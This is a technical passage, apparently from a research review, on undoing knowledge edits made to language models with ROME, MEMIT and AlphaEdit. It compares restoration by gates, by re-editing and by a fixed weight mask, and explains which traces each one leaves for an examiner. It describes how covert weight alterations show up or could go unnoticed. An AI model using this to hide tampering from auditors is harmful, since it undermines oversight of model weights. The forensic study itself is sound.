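The paper's hypothesis is that each edit occupies a few entries within the dominant components of the edited matrix. For AlphaEdit, the GPT-2 XL result fits this well. On Llama 3, the original answer did not return for half the chosen facts, so the edits may lie partly outside the top 512 components, or different facts may share entries. AlphaEdit's constraint does not determine whether an edit lies within the top components of W. P removes the input directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and these need not be the directions that W amplifies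 most, which are its top components.

The paper also used AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back, aiming at the same predictions, and this simpler method did about as well as the gates. On the Llama 3 model edited with AlphaEdit, it restored 51% of the CounterFact facts and kept 79% of the others, compared with 50% and 57% for the gates. On zsRE, the two methods were nearly equal for that model.

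Neither kind of repair clears the weights. The gates change a matrix by the difference between two matrices of rank 256 or 512, so an examiner with the base model would see an additional change of rank up to 512 or 1,024, far more than the original edits produced. Editing a fact back leaves less. If ROME makes an edit with residual r and later another for the same key with residual r′, the total is

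ΔW = (r + r′) kᵀ C⁻¹ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The trace vanishes only if r′ is exactly −r. An editor accepts any value that makes the model give the old answer, so it would normally leave a small ΔW whose rows still point to the subject. Someone with the base model can remove the trace completely by copying the original matrices back.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues report that their mask, which zeroes a fixed selection of weights, reversed 80% of ROME and MEMIT edits in the training set and over 70% in the test set, although the test-set rate for ROME on Qwen2.5 was 68%. Their ROME training set had 3,000 edits from ten relations, such as a person's native language. On ten other relations not used in training, the mask reversed 77% of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and 59% to Llama 3.2.

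They did not try AlphaEdit, but in the later tests by Baser and colleagues, such a mask worked about as well on AlphaEdit's edits as on MEMIT's, or better.

On GPT-2 XL, the mask covers 10% of the matrix, and the average change per entry there is only about a third of the average for the whole matrix, so the mask doesn't mark where the edit is largest. It seems to interrupt a side effect that the edits share. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times the usual contribution to the original answer, and later attention layers then amplified it. The mask brought this attention back towards normal. The layers after the edit had kept processing the original fact much as before, so Holmov and colleagues argue that these editors suppress old knowledge rather than erase it.

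A masked checkpoint is easy to recognise, even without the base model. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so a matrix with 10% of its entries at zero, next to layers with none, is a plain sign that someone has altered it. An examiner who has the base model can also reconstruct the masked part of the ROME update, because the other 90% of the entries still hold the update unchanged. That is more than enough, as with the entries that RECT keeps. With MEMIT, Holmov and colleagues masked only the last edited layer, so the lowest edited layer, from which Sun and colleagues recover the subjects, still holds its full update.
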